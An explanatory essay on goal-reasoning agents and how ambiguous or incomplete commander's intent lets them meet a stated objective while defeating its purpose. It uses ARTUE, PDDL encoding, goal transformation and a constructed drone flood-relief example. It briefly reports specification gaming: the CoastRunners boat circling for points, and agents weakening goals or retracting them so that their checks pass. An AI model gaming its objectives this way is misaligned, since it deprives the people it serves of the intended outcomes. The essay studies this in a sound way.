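# Ambiguous or incomplete mission intent in goal-reasoning agents: how the stated objective is met and its purpose defeated

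## Goal-reasoning agents and the three parts of commander's intent

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an AI system that was rewarded based on its score in the video game CoastRunners. Instead of completing the race, the system drove its boat in small circles to collect power-ups, crashing into other boats. It met the objective its designers had written down but defeated the purpose of that objective.

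Goal reasoning is an agent's ability to create, choose, change and drop its own goals, as well as its plans for reaching them. Researchers have given this ability to software that controls rescue boats, underwater vehicles and combat aircraft, mostly in simulation. Because such an agent can change its goals, its designers need something that it may not change. One candidate is the military practice of stating a commander's intent, a short description of what counts as success in an operation. The designers fix this statement and let the agent revise everything beneath it. The agent can then choose how to reach the stated result. Whether that is also the result its commander wanted depends on the wording, which can be vague, impossible to follow in bad weather, or missing something that turns out to matter.

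### From planning to goal reasoning

A state describes the world at one moment, including where each vehicle is, how much charge it has left and which coast it has searched. A goal is a condition that only some states satisfy. A plan is a sequence of actions that should turn the current state into one that satisfies the goal. A subgoal is a goal that serves a larger one, such as reaching an island in order to search it. For the agents in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011), the planner returns a plan and a list of expectations, which are the conditions that should hold after each action.

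In classical planning, an agent receives a starting state, a goal state and a model of what each action does, then searches for a plan. As Aha explained in *Goal Reasoning* (2018), this formulation doesn't include monitoring the plan's execution, and the agent cannot change the goal. A goal-reasoning agent can change its goal, which Aha expresses with a function borrowed from Michael Cox: β(s, g) → g′. Given the current state s and the current goal g, the function returns a goal g′, which may be new. A classical planner is the special case in which g′ always equals g.

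The extra freedom is useful when designers cannot list the right goal for every situation and an operator is not always available to choose one. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) simulates a world where designers could not write such a list. An agent controls a boat that searches islands for tsunami survivors. Its first goal is to survey the coasts. When it finds survivors, it forms the goal of picking up the nearest one, and when the boat is full, the goal of taking them to base. Waves can sweep people off the boat on the way. If the agent counts fewer people at the base than its records show, it forms the goal of returning to the area it surveyed last to look for the missing. A rule written by the designers allows it to do this without an order.

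Goal-driven autonomy is a four-step model of this kind of behaviour. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced it together with ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), an early agent that they tested in a US Navy training simulator. In one scenario a ship is carrying cargo when a severe storm comes up. The agent works through it like this:

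1. It detects a discrepancy, a difference between what it expected to observe and what it observes. ARTUE subtracts one set of facts from the other, and what remains here is signs of a storm that the plan did not predict.
2. It explains the discrepancy by hypothesising a cause, in this case an approaching storm.
3. It nominates goals. ARTUE relies on rules from human experts, each of which pairs a kind of situation with a suitable goal and a level of importance. The storm calls for shelter.
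4. It manages the set of goals: it adds, deletes or modifies pending ones and passes the next to the planner. Shelter comes first, and the delivery waits until the storm has gone.

An adaptation of ARTUE later steered a real underwater vehicle in Chesapeake Bay. Aha reports six trials, three of them with a simulated hostile vessel that sent out sonar pings. In each of those three, the agent detected the pings, explained them and formed the goal of retreating to a safe point. The scenarios were simple and the water was calm, and the research team had defined retreat as the correct response to a ping.

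McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, doubt that an agent needs a separate component for any of this. Molineaux and colleagues found that each of ARTUE's components contributed to its performance, but McKenney and Ruml consider that weak evidence, because removing the carburettor also stops an engine, yet fuel injection may still be the better design. They propose a planner that samples possible worlds, plans in each of them and takes the action with the lowest average cost. They tested it on 200 random grid worlds in which a navy ship protects cargo ships from hidden submarines, and it did better than fixed patrols and simple reactive rules. They did not run ARTUE on the same grid, so the comparison with goal-driven autonomy is indirect.

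The dispute matters less to the question of intent than it seems to. McKenney and Ruml's ship also has a top-level objective that it may not revise, which is to minimise a sum of fixed costs: 80 for the loss of a cargo ship, 40 for its own loss and 1 for every move. If those figures misstate the navy's priorities, the planner will minimise the wrong sum.

### Purpose, key tasks and end state

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) treats commander's intent as a succinct description of success. It is meant to let subordinates keep working towards the results the commander wants without new orders, "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Commanders choose its format and may include a purpose, key tasks and an end state.

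The purpose is the broader reason for the mission. It goes beyond the "why" of the mission statement and relates the unit's work to what the higher commander is trying to achieve. Key tasks are activities that the force as a whole must perform to reach the end state, such as controlling a piece of terrain. They belong to no particular unit, though a unit may infer work of its own from them, and under the doctrine, commanders attach a purpose to each one. The end state is the set of conditions that should hold when the operation is over, and it can cover the commander's own force, the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population. The statement of intent should be a brief paragraph that soldiers two echelons down can remember. Other armies divide intent differently. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which names purpose, method and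 end state.

The intent guides the choice of a course of action during planning and sets the limits on subordinates' initiative during execution. Subordinates follow the plan until they realise it no longer suits the situation. They then act on their own responsibility to achieve the intent, and report when they can. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an Army War College article, likewise treats the higher command's intent as the source of these limits.

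The U.S. Army traces this way of commanding to the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. Prussian reformers had concluded that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. They gave those commanders a goal, resources and a time frame. They also expected the commanders to adapt, even if that meant breaking earlier instructions, so this tradition treats abandoning a plan to serve the intent as obedience.

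### Why designers would fix the intent

The conditions that made armies delegate also hold for machines. Aha notes that an underwater vehicle may be out of contact with its operators for weeks, and in war an adversary can interfere with the radio link that remote control depends on. Unforeseen events will occur in the meantime. Hepworth and colleagues add that requiring a person to supervise each action loses the fast decisions that were the reason for using the machine. They therefore propose that a machine should act autonomously within the bounds of a human commander's intent, rather than under an operator who directly oversees it and can intervene.

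Safety is another reason to keep an agent's mission fixed. Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and asks how to ensure that an agent's goal changes stay consistent with its command's intent. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates an agent's mission, the "why", from its goals, the "how", and observes that designers can add or modify goals without changing the mission. The mission intent then serves as the top-level goal, which the agent may not change.

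Commander's intent may lose some of its meaning, though, when it is given to software instead of soldiers. Under Army doctrine, commanders write the intent personally and, where possible, deliver it face to face, so that subordinates can clear up specific points on the spot. Those subordinates share the commander's doctrine, professional education and vocabulary, so a lieutenant can fill the gaps in a short paragraph from years of training. An agent has only the paragraph and whatever background its designers supplied. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce an assessment, from a 2020 work by Bunker, of which principles of mission command apply to machines. In that assessment, risk acceptance applies, mutual trust does not, and commander's intent is marked "Yes and No" because so much depends on the context.

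### Divergence, failure and disobedience

The stated objective is the mission as written or encoded, and it is all that an agent can check itself against. In the rescue boat, this check is a logical test on the current state. Each goal has a "succeeded" condition, and the agent drops the goal once that condition is true. The intended outcomes are those that the person who gave the mission would accept as fulfilling its purpose. The agent does not represent them separately, so they influence its behaviour only as far as the tests capture them.

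Divergence occurs when an agent's result satisfies the stated objective but is not one of the intended outcomes. The nearest established term is specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define, according to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), as behaviour that satisfies an objective's literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a wider category, in which an agent fulfils the letter of a request but violates its spirit or an unstated constraint. It includes cases where an agent delivers what the user wanted by unacceptable means. Such a case counts as divergence only if the means make the whole result unacceptable to the person who gave the mission.

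Plain failure is a result outside both sets. The agent has a fair chance of catching it, since a test comes out false or an observation contradicts an expectation, and the four steps of goal-driven autonomy begin. Divergence need not set them off. The expectations come from the plan and the plan comes from the stated objective, so events can match every expectation while the mission's point is lost. (A result can also fall in W but outside M. The agent then misses the letter of its mission, and its commander is content anyway.)

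An agent is disobedient if it sets aside the mission it was given, whatever the result, but it can diverge while still pursuing that mission. *R-HTN* (2026) uses the name "Compliant" for agents that attempt the user's tasks without any other consideration, and an agent of this type can still diverge.

### A flood-relief mission

The following mission is a constructed example, and any numbers that go with it are illustrative. It has a real relative in Aha's work, a simulation in which a goal-reasoning system directed two vehicles to survey an airport and two office buildings after a disaster. Here a river has flooded a town, and a relief coordinator puts an agent in charge of two drones with this statement of intent:

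- Purpose: "help the people cut off by the water".
- Key tasks: "survey districts A, B and C" and "keep the radio relay over the bridge up at all times".
- End state: "all three districts surveyed, drones back at base".

The agent may not alter the statement, but it decides which drone does what, the order of the districts, and how to respond to anything unexpected. If all goes well, one drone hovers over the bridge as the relay while the other surveys A, B and C, and both fly home after the last survey. "At all times" must therefore mean for as long as the surveys last, because otherwise the relay drone could never return and the end state could not be reached. In Sifakis's terms, the relay is an invariant goal, which the agent must maintain continuously and never completes, while each survey is a transient goal, which it can finish and set aside.

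Software can test the key tasks and the end state fairly directly. The purpose is harder to test, because someone first has to choose a measure of "help". The coordinator left out the purpose of each key task, which Army doctrine would have included, so the agent has no record of who depends on the relay or what the surveys should find.

Suppose the designers count the people as helped once a map of the flood has reached the base. If a drone runs out of charge over district C and the survey stays unfinished, the mission fails, and the agent's own checks show it. If the agent skips district C because it prioritizes an aim of its own, it disobeys. But the drones may also map the water in all three districts, hold the relay, deliver the map and land, while the families on the roofs are no closer to being rescued or fed. The agent's checks then all pass, but the coordinator has none of the outcomes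 the mission was meant to produce.

Three faults in a statement of intent can lead an agent to meet the stated objective but defeat its purpose. First, the wording may have several readings, so that the agent acts on one sense of "help" when the coordinator meant another. Second, no plan may satisfy the whole statement in some circumstances. For example, a single working drone cannot hover over the bridge and survey district C at the same time, so the agent can only satisfy part of the statement and treat that part as the mission. Third, the statement may permit unwanted outcomes that the coordinator did not foresee and so did not rule out.

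## How an agent gets from a mission statement to its own subgoals

Before an agent can plan for a mission such as "help the people cut off by the water", a person or a program has to turn the phrase into conditions that software can test. The agent then forms its own goals, selects one, plans actions to achieve it, and revises the goal when events interfere. Each step fixes part of what the mission means, and after the first step the agent often makes these choices alone.

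### Turning words into testable conditions

Many planners take problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a PDDL specification has two files. The domain file defines types of object, predicates (facts that can be true of those objects) and actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects in one task, the facts true at the start and the goal conditions. A domain file for the flood mission might contain predicates for a surveyed district, a working relay and a drone's position. The end state is then only five facts: surveyed(A), surveyed(B), surveyed(C), and each of the two drones at base.

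The agent can represent a mission only in terms of its domain's predicates. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) lists test goals for a shooting game whose domain file models weapons, ammunition and health. "Eliminate bot b1" can be written in PDDL, but "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" cannot, presumably because no predicate records which weapon was used. A translator that had to return something might drop "with a shotgun", and a kill with a pistol would then satisfy the goal. The flood domain has no predicate for a rescued person, so "help" can only be expressed there as surveys, positions and a relay.

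A planner exposes some encoding mistakes, because a problem file that omits an object or misuses a predicate may be invalid or unsolvable. It does not expose a goal that is well formed but wrong. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), language models produce syntactically correct PDDL more than 96% of the time, but the meaning is right in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases on the Planetarium benchmark. That benchmark dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. Verifying a formal goal is still difficult because it requires another formal version that is already correct. The flood coordinator has only the original sentence, without the reference answers that a benchmark provides.

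Designers who encode a mission by hand face the same choice. In the disaster simulation that resembles the flood mission, the vehicles had to find a local official and establish communications. The designers measured progress by the uncertainty left in each survey, which they defined as the remaining length of the search pattern. This uncertainty reaches zero when the vehicles finish the pattern, whether or not they have found the official.

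### Satisfying outcomes and intended outcomes

Encoding a mission statement determines which outcomes satisfy it, and there are usually many because a goal leaves most facts open. If the flood domain has 20 true-or-false facts and the goal specifies five of them, 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations satisfy it. Many of those are physically impossible, but nothing in the goal favours the ones the coordinator intended.

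*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) defines a specified goal as misaligned with the user's true goal if the robot can reach a final state that satisfies the specified goal but not the true one. For example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea, hoping for good leaves. The easiest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones left at the bottom of a cupboard. In this model the user states only part of the true goal, so every state that satisfies the true goal also satisfies the stated one, and I lies wholly inside S. In other cases the two sets may only partly overlap.

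Misalignment in this sense makes divergence possible, but the agent diverges only if it also prefers an outcome in S that lies outside I. An agent that minimises cost will do so when the lowest-cost outcome it can reach in S lies outside I. If outcomes inside and outside I tie for the lowest cost, the result depends on how the planner breaks ties. If the agent can reach no outcome in both sets, it can satisfy the statement only by diverging.

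In the flood mission, suppose a drone can photograph district B from 120 metres for 30 units of charge or from 40 metres for 50 units. Both passes show where the water is, but only the low pass shows who is on the roofs, which is what the coordinator needs. Both make surveyed(B) true, so an agent that saves charge takes the high pass. The designers could shrink S by requiring photographs from below 60 metres, or they could add a penalty of more than 20 units to the high pass. Both fixes work only if someone anticipates that altitude matters.

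The coordinator may have had no reason to specify low photographs. Mechergui and Sreedharan trace misalignment to the difference between what a robot can do and what its user believes it can do. Someone who has only seen drones fly low will assume that the photographs will be taken from low altitude. Their definition of misalignment also depends on the robot's actions and starting state, so the same goal can be safe with one robot and misaligned with another. A drone that could not fly above 60 metres would have had to take the useful photographs. Better equipment can therefore make an unchanged mission statement incomplete. A richer set of goals, which Sifakis associates with greater autonomy, also gives the agent more ways to satisfy the mission without serving its purpose.

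*Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024) measures the gap by counting the facts that differ between the final state a person expects and the one the robot reaches. The worst case is the largest count for any pairing of a plan the person might expect with a plan the robot might execute. Designers can try to reduce this maximum by changing the environment. But the count gives every fact the same weight. A drone on the wrong landing pad adds as much as a family still on a roof, so a low count does not guarantee that the result lies in I.

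### Forming goals by rule

With S in place, the agent needs goals that suit its current situation. ARTUE and the rescue boat both use hand-written rules to produce them. In Rizzo and colleagues' design, the boat checks its rules in a fixed order and acts on the first that applies. Delivering a full load comes first, then picking up the closest survivor whose position the agent remembers, then looking for people who have fallen overboard, and finally surveying more coast.

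That order contains a judgement about whom to save. Someone swept off the boat by a wave has to wait as long as the agent remembers where any other survivor is, and the agent goes to the closest survivor first even if another is in greater danger. These priorities may be sensible, since a known position is more useful than a guess, but the designers added them. A coastguard officer would not see them in the instruction to find and rescue survivors.

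Rules also cover only the situations their designers anticipated. During one test of goal-driven autonomy on an underwater vehicle, the low-level control software could not work out how the vehicle was moving. The vehicle strayed far from its course, but the software did not report this, so the agent had nothing to respond to. Rules can fail even when the agent does receive the observation. If the designers of the flood drones wrote rules only for low charge, high wind and a lost relay, a drone that finds a family stranded on a roof has no rule that turns the sighting into a goal, so it photographs the roof and flies on.

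A standing desire can give an agent goals in far more situations than a single rule could. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from simulated air combat. An agent has a desire to ensure human safety, and when the enemy shoots down a crewed aircraft on its team, it forms the goal of defending the crash site. The desire still needs a link to a concrete goal, and defending the site is only one of several ways to protect a pilot, while another, such as drawing the enemy away, might be better.

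### Selecting a goal by score

An agent with several goals must choose among them. Rizzo and colleagues' agent keeps its goals in a stack and always selects the top one, so a newly formed goal interrupts the current goal, which the agent resumes later. *Domain-Independent Heuristics for Goal Formulation* (Wilson, Molineaux and Aha, 2013) describes M-ARTUE, an extension of ARTUE that instead scores goals against a few general motivators, which are built-in desires that the agent can evaluate from its planning model without extra knowledge of the domain.

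Each motivator m has an urgency, u_m(s), which is the strength of the need in the current state s. It also has a fitness function, f_m(X_g), which measures how well a plan for goal g would serve that need. Here X_g is the sequence of states that the agent expects to pass through while carrying out the plan. The agent selects the goal with the highest score:

score(g) = Σ_m u_m(s) × f_m(X_g)

M-ARTUE has three motivators. The social motivator favours plans that achieve an operator's goal, and it becomes more urgent the longer the agent goes without achieving one. The opportunity motivator favours plans that conserve resources and keep actions available, and it becomes more urgent as resources and available actions decrease. The exploration motivator favours states that the agent has not visited, and its urgency starts high and falls with time.

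Two motivators are enough to show how an operator's goal can lose. In the flood mission, let social urgency be 0.5 and opportunity urgency 0.9, because the drone's charge is low. The agent compares surveying district B with recharging:

| Goal | Social term | Opportunity term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey B | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Recharge | 0.5 × 0 = 0.00 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 |

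The drone recharges. If social urgency then rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the survey scores 0.80 + 0.09 = 0.89 and becomes the top-ranked goal. The survey overtakes recharging once social urgency passes 0.63. Recharging first may be what the coordinator would want, but the coordinator's goal is only one term in a sum, so a large enough need can outweigh it. To keep the mission fixed, designers would have to take it out of the sum and require every candidate goal to serve it.

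Even a very strong social motivator cannot correct a bad encoding. Suppose the agent can form two versions of the survey goal, one with a low pass and one with a high pass. Both satisfy the operator's goal as written, so both have a social fitness of 1. The high pass leaves more charge, so suppose its opportunity fitness is 0.3 and the low pass's is 0.1. At a social urgency of 0.5, the high pass scores 0.77 and the low pass 0.59. At 0.8, they score 1.07 and 0.89. The margin is 0.18 at any social urgency, because the motivator measures service to the stated goal and both versions serve it equally.

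In tests, M-ARTUE guided up to three simulated Mars rovers past hazards to assigned destinations within a limited number of actions. Across three levels of difficulty, it performed about as well as ARTUE, although it had no selection rules written for the domain. This result is good evidence that general motivators can replace some expert knowledge. The tests barely measure faithfulness to an operator's purpose, because a goal of reaching a destination is hard to misread.

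In *La VIDA*, Addison considers the harder case of an agent on a long deployment that finds its goals invalid and has little guidance on what to do next. Addison proposes that the agent adopt new goals that are broadly useful, suit its existing skills and align with societal norms. Such goals could keep an isolated agent out of trouble, but they may not serve the particular purpose for which a commander sent it.

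### Refining a goal into action

Roberts and colleagues place all these decisions in a goal lifecycle, a sequence of strategies that takes a goal from creation to completion or abandonment. In the flood mission, the agent can choose how to interpret its instructions at almost every stage of this lifecycle.

| Strategy | What the agent does | What the choice can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Formulate | Creates a goal and its first constraints | Whether helping people calls for a survey of B |
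| Select | Chooses a goal to pursue | Whether B comes before C |
| Expand | Finds one or more ways to achieve the goal | Which flights count as a survey |
| Commit | Picks the best of these by some measure of quality | Whether charge matters more than detail |
| Dispatch | Sends the chosen plan for execution | Little beyond the timing |
| Monitor | Watches for notable events and evaluates their effect on the goal | Whether a family on a roof counts as notable |
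| Resolve | Adjusts expectations, repairs or replaces the plan, defers the goal or forms a new one | How much of the survey the agent may give up |

The agent can also drop a goal at any point before finishing it. Rizzo and colleagues give each goal an "unachievable" condition to test for this, in addition to its "succeeded" condition.

Refinement adds constraints to a goal. Roberts and colleagues distinguish the constraints that an operator or another process gives the agent from those that the agent adds itself. In the flood mission, the statement of intent supplies the given constraints, and the agent adds the route, the altitude and the order of the districts. Each addition leaves fewer ways to carry out the goal. If every step is sound, the final plan still satisfies the statement, so refinement keeps the agent inside S, but it does not steer the agent towards I. For example, once the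 agent adds "fly above 100 metres to save charge", it has ruled out every low pass, and all later planning starts from the options that remain.

Monitoring can lose information in a similar way. Roberts and colleagues describe a vehicle that navigates between two points through a current. It should stay within a preferred corridor and must stay within a larger box. If the current pushes it out of the corridor, the agent can repair its plan or widen the corridor in its expectations to match the drift. If it widens the corridor, it will ignore later deviations within the new bounds. Widening the corridor is reasonable when the forecast of the current was wrong. But if a survey drone responded to blurred photographs by changing its expectations to include blur, it would remove the discrepancy that might have shown the survey to be useless.

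### Changing a goal that the agent cannot meet

Sometimes no plan satisfies the current goal. Cox and Veloso (1998), in *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning*, proposed that an agent in a changing world should be able to change its goals as well as its plans. They classified goal transformations, mainly those that respond to changes in resources, and implemented several in a planning system. One transformation, generalisation, replaces a goal with a less demanding one of the same kind. Later work on goal operations extended the idea to forming, selecting, monitoring and delegating goals.

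The agent architecture MIDCA applied generalisation to a world of toy blocks. The agent had to build towers with mortar between the blocks, but its mortar supply was limited. When it ran short, the agent changed the goal "A is stably on B", which needs mortar, to "A is on B", which does not. A tower earned one point for each block and another for each mortar joint. Over 260 runs with different amounts of mortar and numbers of goals, the agent scored higher under scarcity if it could change its goals. With fixed goals, its score fell to zero when mortar was too scarce.

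The benefit depends on the scoring. A tower of four blocks earns seven points with three mortar joints and four points without mortar, so the designers had already decided that the weaker tower was worth more than half as much. If the tower had to bear a load, the version without mortar might be worth nothing. Weakening a goal enlarges S, and only the person who set the goal can say whether any of the added outcomes belong to I. The paper reporting the experiment warns of the extreme case, in which an agent retracts all its goals and succeeds by doing nothing.

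Holding the mission intent fixed prevents that extreme, since the agent cannot retract the top-level goal, but it can still weaken the subgoals. If the drone cannot photograph every street in district B, the agent may have it photograph only the main roads. The mission still passes if the test for surveyed(B) checks only whether the drone completed its route.

Suspending a goal is often safer than weakening it. In a 2013 workshop volume that Aha and two colleagues edited, Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues describe a simulated car that meets ice while turning a corner. When the driving agent stuck to its route, it responded to the loss of traction by turning the wheel further and hit a building. When it could reconsider its goals, it suspended the route and gave priority to regaining control. It steered in the direction of movement, braked, missed the turn and stopped beyond the ice. It then planned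 a new route to the original destination, which had remained its goal throughout.

### Goal reasoning as planning at several levels

Paredes and Ruml (2017), in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, question whether an agent needs a separate goal reasoner to do any of this. They built Harvester World, a grid game with the main features of earlier goal-reasoning tests, including hidden food, hidden obstacles and an enemy. Their agent used only a planner that samples possible worlds, with no goal-reasoning component. McKenney and Ruml later used a similar planner for their navy ship.

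The planner behaved much like a goal reasoner. In one scenario, the harvester set out for food seven cells from base, found some at the fourth cell and took that home instead. In another, the planner sent a defender along before any enemy had appeared. In a third, it gave up on food that was blocked by obstacles and went for the other supply. Paredes and Ruml ran one instance each of the first and third scenarios and ten of the second, and did not compare the planner with a goal reasoner. These runs show that such behaviour does not require a separate goal-reasoning module, but not that the planner would do better than one.

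This view leaves fewer places for the mission's meaning to be lost, because a single reward function replaces both the formulation rules, which can have gaps, and the separate priorities, which need maintaining. But the reward function then has to express the whole mission. Harvester World gives 50 points for delivering food and takes away 1 for each move and 10 for each step that the harvester spends in the same cell as an enemy. A ten-move trip with three such steps still earns 50 − 10 − 30 = 10 points, so it scores better than staying at home. If the harvester had a crew, its owner might not accept that risk for any number of deliveries. As with the navy ship's fixed costs, better planning would not reveal the mistake in the reward function.

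For larger missions, Paredes and Ruml suggest that several planners could work at different levels of abstraction. A high-level planner might produce steps such as "rescue survivors", each of which becomes a goal for a lower-level planner. The lower planner then needs a condition for when the survivors count as rescued, which raises the encoding problem again. The higher plan could act as a tunnel that limits which states the lower planner may consider, but a mistaken higher plan would then rule out the right course of action. The higher plan could instead serve as advice from which the lower planner may depart. The lower planner could then recover from a mistake in the higher plan, provided that its own costs favour the intended outcome.

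## Vague purposes that allow several readings

The purpose is usually the least precise part of a statement of intent, because it has to remain valid however the operation turns out. "Help the people cut off by the water" is both ambiguous and vague. An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more definite readings, and "help" could mean reaching as many people as possible or preventing as many deaths as possible. Vague expressions have no definite threshold. Water around a house may be ankle-deep or up to the roof, and no particular depth marks the point where the people inside become "cut off".

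An agent can often resolve an ambiguity by gathering information. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a program that carried out users' requests on the early internet. When told to "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU", it had to determine which Mitchell the user meant before it could plan a delivery. Its records were incomplete, so they might list only one Mitchell even if Carnegie Mellon University had several. It therefore ran a directory command that listed every Mitchell at the university and, if there were several, asked the user to choose.

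Vagueness is harder to resolve because there may be no fact to look up. The coordinator may never have considered how deep the water must be, so asking would prompt a new decision. The planner still needs a true-or-false test, so someone has to pick a number. If a designer picks 50 centimetres, a family surrounded by 49 centimetres of water would be excluded.

### Two readings of "help"

Suppose the drones have finished their surveys and one has 60 units of energy left for a second flight. It can now contact people and drop equipment to them, and contact saves anyone who would otherwise have died. Each energy figure below includes the flight home.

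| District | People | Risk of death | Energy cost | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1% | 20 | 0.4 |
| B | 6 | 50% | 60 | 3.0 |
| C | 25 | 2% | 40 | 0.5 |

The drone can visit A and C together, or B alone. If the purpose means "reach the most people", it should visit A and C, where it reaches 65 people instead of 6. If the purpose means "save those in danger", it should visit B, where it averts 3.0 expected deaths instead of 0.9. Both flights are compatible with the key tasks and the end state, so these do not help the agent choose. If the agent takes the first reading and the coordinator meant the second, 2.1 more people would die on average, while the agent's own checks would show 65 people helped.

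Even if contact doesn't save everyone, B keeps its lead as long as contact saves the same fraction of people in each district. The order reverses only if contact works less than 30% as well in B as in the other two districts.

The two readings can lead to the same flight. If the risk in B is 15%, visiting B would avert 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 deaths, the same as visiting A and C. Below 15%, the drone should go to A and C under either reading. A designer who tested the agent only on mild floods would see it choose correctly every time and would not learn which reading it was using.

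"Danger" is still vague under the second reading. Suppose the designers have the agent count the people in danger and reach as many of them as it can. They must then choose the minimum risk that counts as danger. The coordinator never mentioned this figure, yet changing it by one percentage point can change where the drone goes. At 1%, everyone counts and the drone goes to A and C. At 2%, the people in A no longer count, but the 25 in C still outnumber the 6 in B, so the drone goes to C. At 3%, only the people in B count, so the drone goes there.

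Measuring expected deaths requires no such threshold, because each person counts in proportion to their risk of dying. But 50 people at 2% risk then count the same as 2 people at 50%, and the coordinator might reject that too.

### The purpose framework

*A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to locate such disagreements. It deals with open-ended learning robots, which set their own goals as they explore and can spend a long time acquiring skills that nobody wants. In the framework, a human purpose specifies what people want a robot to learn, do or avoid, whatever domain (or setting) it works in. For the purpose "sorting fruits into different containers", the human goal in one domain might be to put bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate. In a domain with other fruit, it might be to put the apples in a pot and the pears on a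 plate.

In the framework, a robot purpose is the robot's counterpart of a human purpose and is also independent of the domain. Some robot purposes are needs, which designers build in, such as keeping the battery charged. Others are missions, which the robot learns from people. In each domain, the robot turns its purposes into robot goals, represented in terms of its own observations.

The formal definition starts from an encoding space E, whose points describe situations along the dimensions that matter for one purpose. A utility function f gives each point a value, and the purpose P consists of the points whose value is not zero:

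P = {e ∈ E | f(e) ≠ 0}

If someone wants apples in a basket on the table, the dimensions might be the number of apples in the basket and the basket's distance from the table. Utility rises with the number of apples and falls with the distance. Negative values can represent situations to avoid.

People and robots have different senses, so nobody can compare their goals directly. Baldassarre and colleagues instead compare the states of the world that those goals specify. Their condition, triangular alignment, holds when the human's purpose and goal lead to the same states as the robot's purpose and goal. In the flood mission, the robot's states correspond to S, the outcomes that satisfy the stated objective, and the human's states correspond to I, the intended outcomes. Under full alignment, S and I would be identical. According to an early version of the framework, a partial match may still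 serve the user well, though divergence remains possible.

The framework separates two ways the flood agent could go wrong. The alignment problem is to make the robot's purpose match the human's. The agent fails at this if it values people contacted when the coordinator values deaths averted. The grounding problem is to turn a purpose into suitable goals in a particular domain. An agent that correctly aims to prevent deaths fails at grounding if it mistakes the roofs in B for dry ground and sends the drone elsewhere. A better map of B would fix the grounding error, but an agent with the wrong purpose would still have that purpose in the next flood.

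Baldassarre and colleagues discuss several ways to achieve alignment. Designers can build the purpose in, if they can express it accurately. The robot can infer it from examples, but these take the user time to provide, and the robot has to generalise from a limited number. Or the user can state it in natural language, so that the human and the robot share the same sentence. They warn, however, that language is ambiguous and partly subjective, so each side may still ground that sentence differently. For example, the coordinator and the agent could both store "help the people cut off by the water" word for word while one took it to mean B and the other A and C, and checking that nobody had altered the statement would not reveal the difference.

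A purpose may also leave open how many suitable states the robot must learn to reach. The framework calls a purpose extrinsic if the user is satisfied when the robot can reliably reach at least one, and intrinsic if the robot should master all of them or as many as possible. "Learn to put fruit in containers" could be either. If it is read as extrinsic, the robot has finished learning once it can reliably put one pear in one basket.

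A robot with several purposes also needs a priority for each. Baldassarre and colleagues multiply the utility of each purpose by its priority and add the results. In their hypothetical scenario, a robot has a mission to visit a person during the day and a need to recharge. With priorities of 10 for the visits and 2 for charging, it keeps visiting and risks a flat battery. After seeing this, the user lowers the priority of the visits to 5, and the robot balances the two. The instruction to visit during the day did not specify how to weigh visits against charging. The user found an acceptable priority by trial and error, which a relief coordinator may not have time to do.

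### Translating unclear requests into drives

Two members of the same group later built a system that uses language models to turn a spoken or written purpose into missions. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) tested it in *From Language to Drives* on three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets and stacking cylinders by size. They wrote 15 unclear requests for each task, such as "Place the apples where they belong".

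One model rewrites the request as a full description. A second divides the description into missions and gives each a weight. A third writes a formula for each mission, called a drive, that measures how urgently the robot should act. The drive should reach zero only when the mission is complete. For a red apple that belongs on the right side of the table, the drive is max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the apple's position from left to right, so "the right side" begins at exactly 0.5.

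The models could not have worked out some of the intended results from the words. In the sorting task, the red cylinder belonged in the green basket and the blue cylinder in the yellow one. General knowledge helps a model interpret "sort by colour", but not find that pairing. On a measure where 1 means identical meaning, the original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6 against the full descriptions. When the model rewrote the requests without consulting the user, part of the gap remained, even if the model had a picture of the intended result. Dialogue with the user closed most of it.

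Even with dialogue, 6 of 15 sets of drives in the stacking task were invalid, which Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute to ambiguity left in the longer descriptions. When they repeated the translation, a well-specified purpose produced essentially the same valid drives each time, whereas an ambiguous one often produced different sets, some of them invalid. In each run, the system settled on one reading instead of keeping several open, and that reading could change from run to run.

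They suggest treating this variation as a sign that a purpose needs clarification. That seems sensible, though they give no figures for how often it occurred. Consistent results would be weaker evidence that a purpose is clear, because a model might read "help" as "reach the most people" every time and still be wrong about what the coordinator meant.

How a robot interprets a purpose can also affect what it learns. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025), a language model identifies the objects relevant to the user's purpose, and the robot focuses on exploring them. In tests that included distractor objects, the robot learned more about the relevant objects in a limited time than earlier open-ended learning systems did. If the model misinterpreted the purpose, the robot would presumably learn to use the wrong objects just as efficiently.

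### Finding out a fact or making it true

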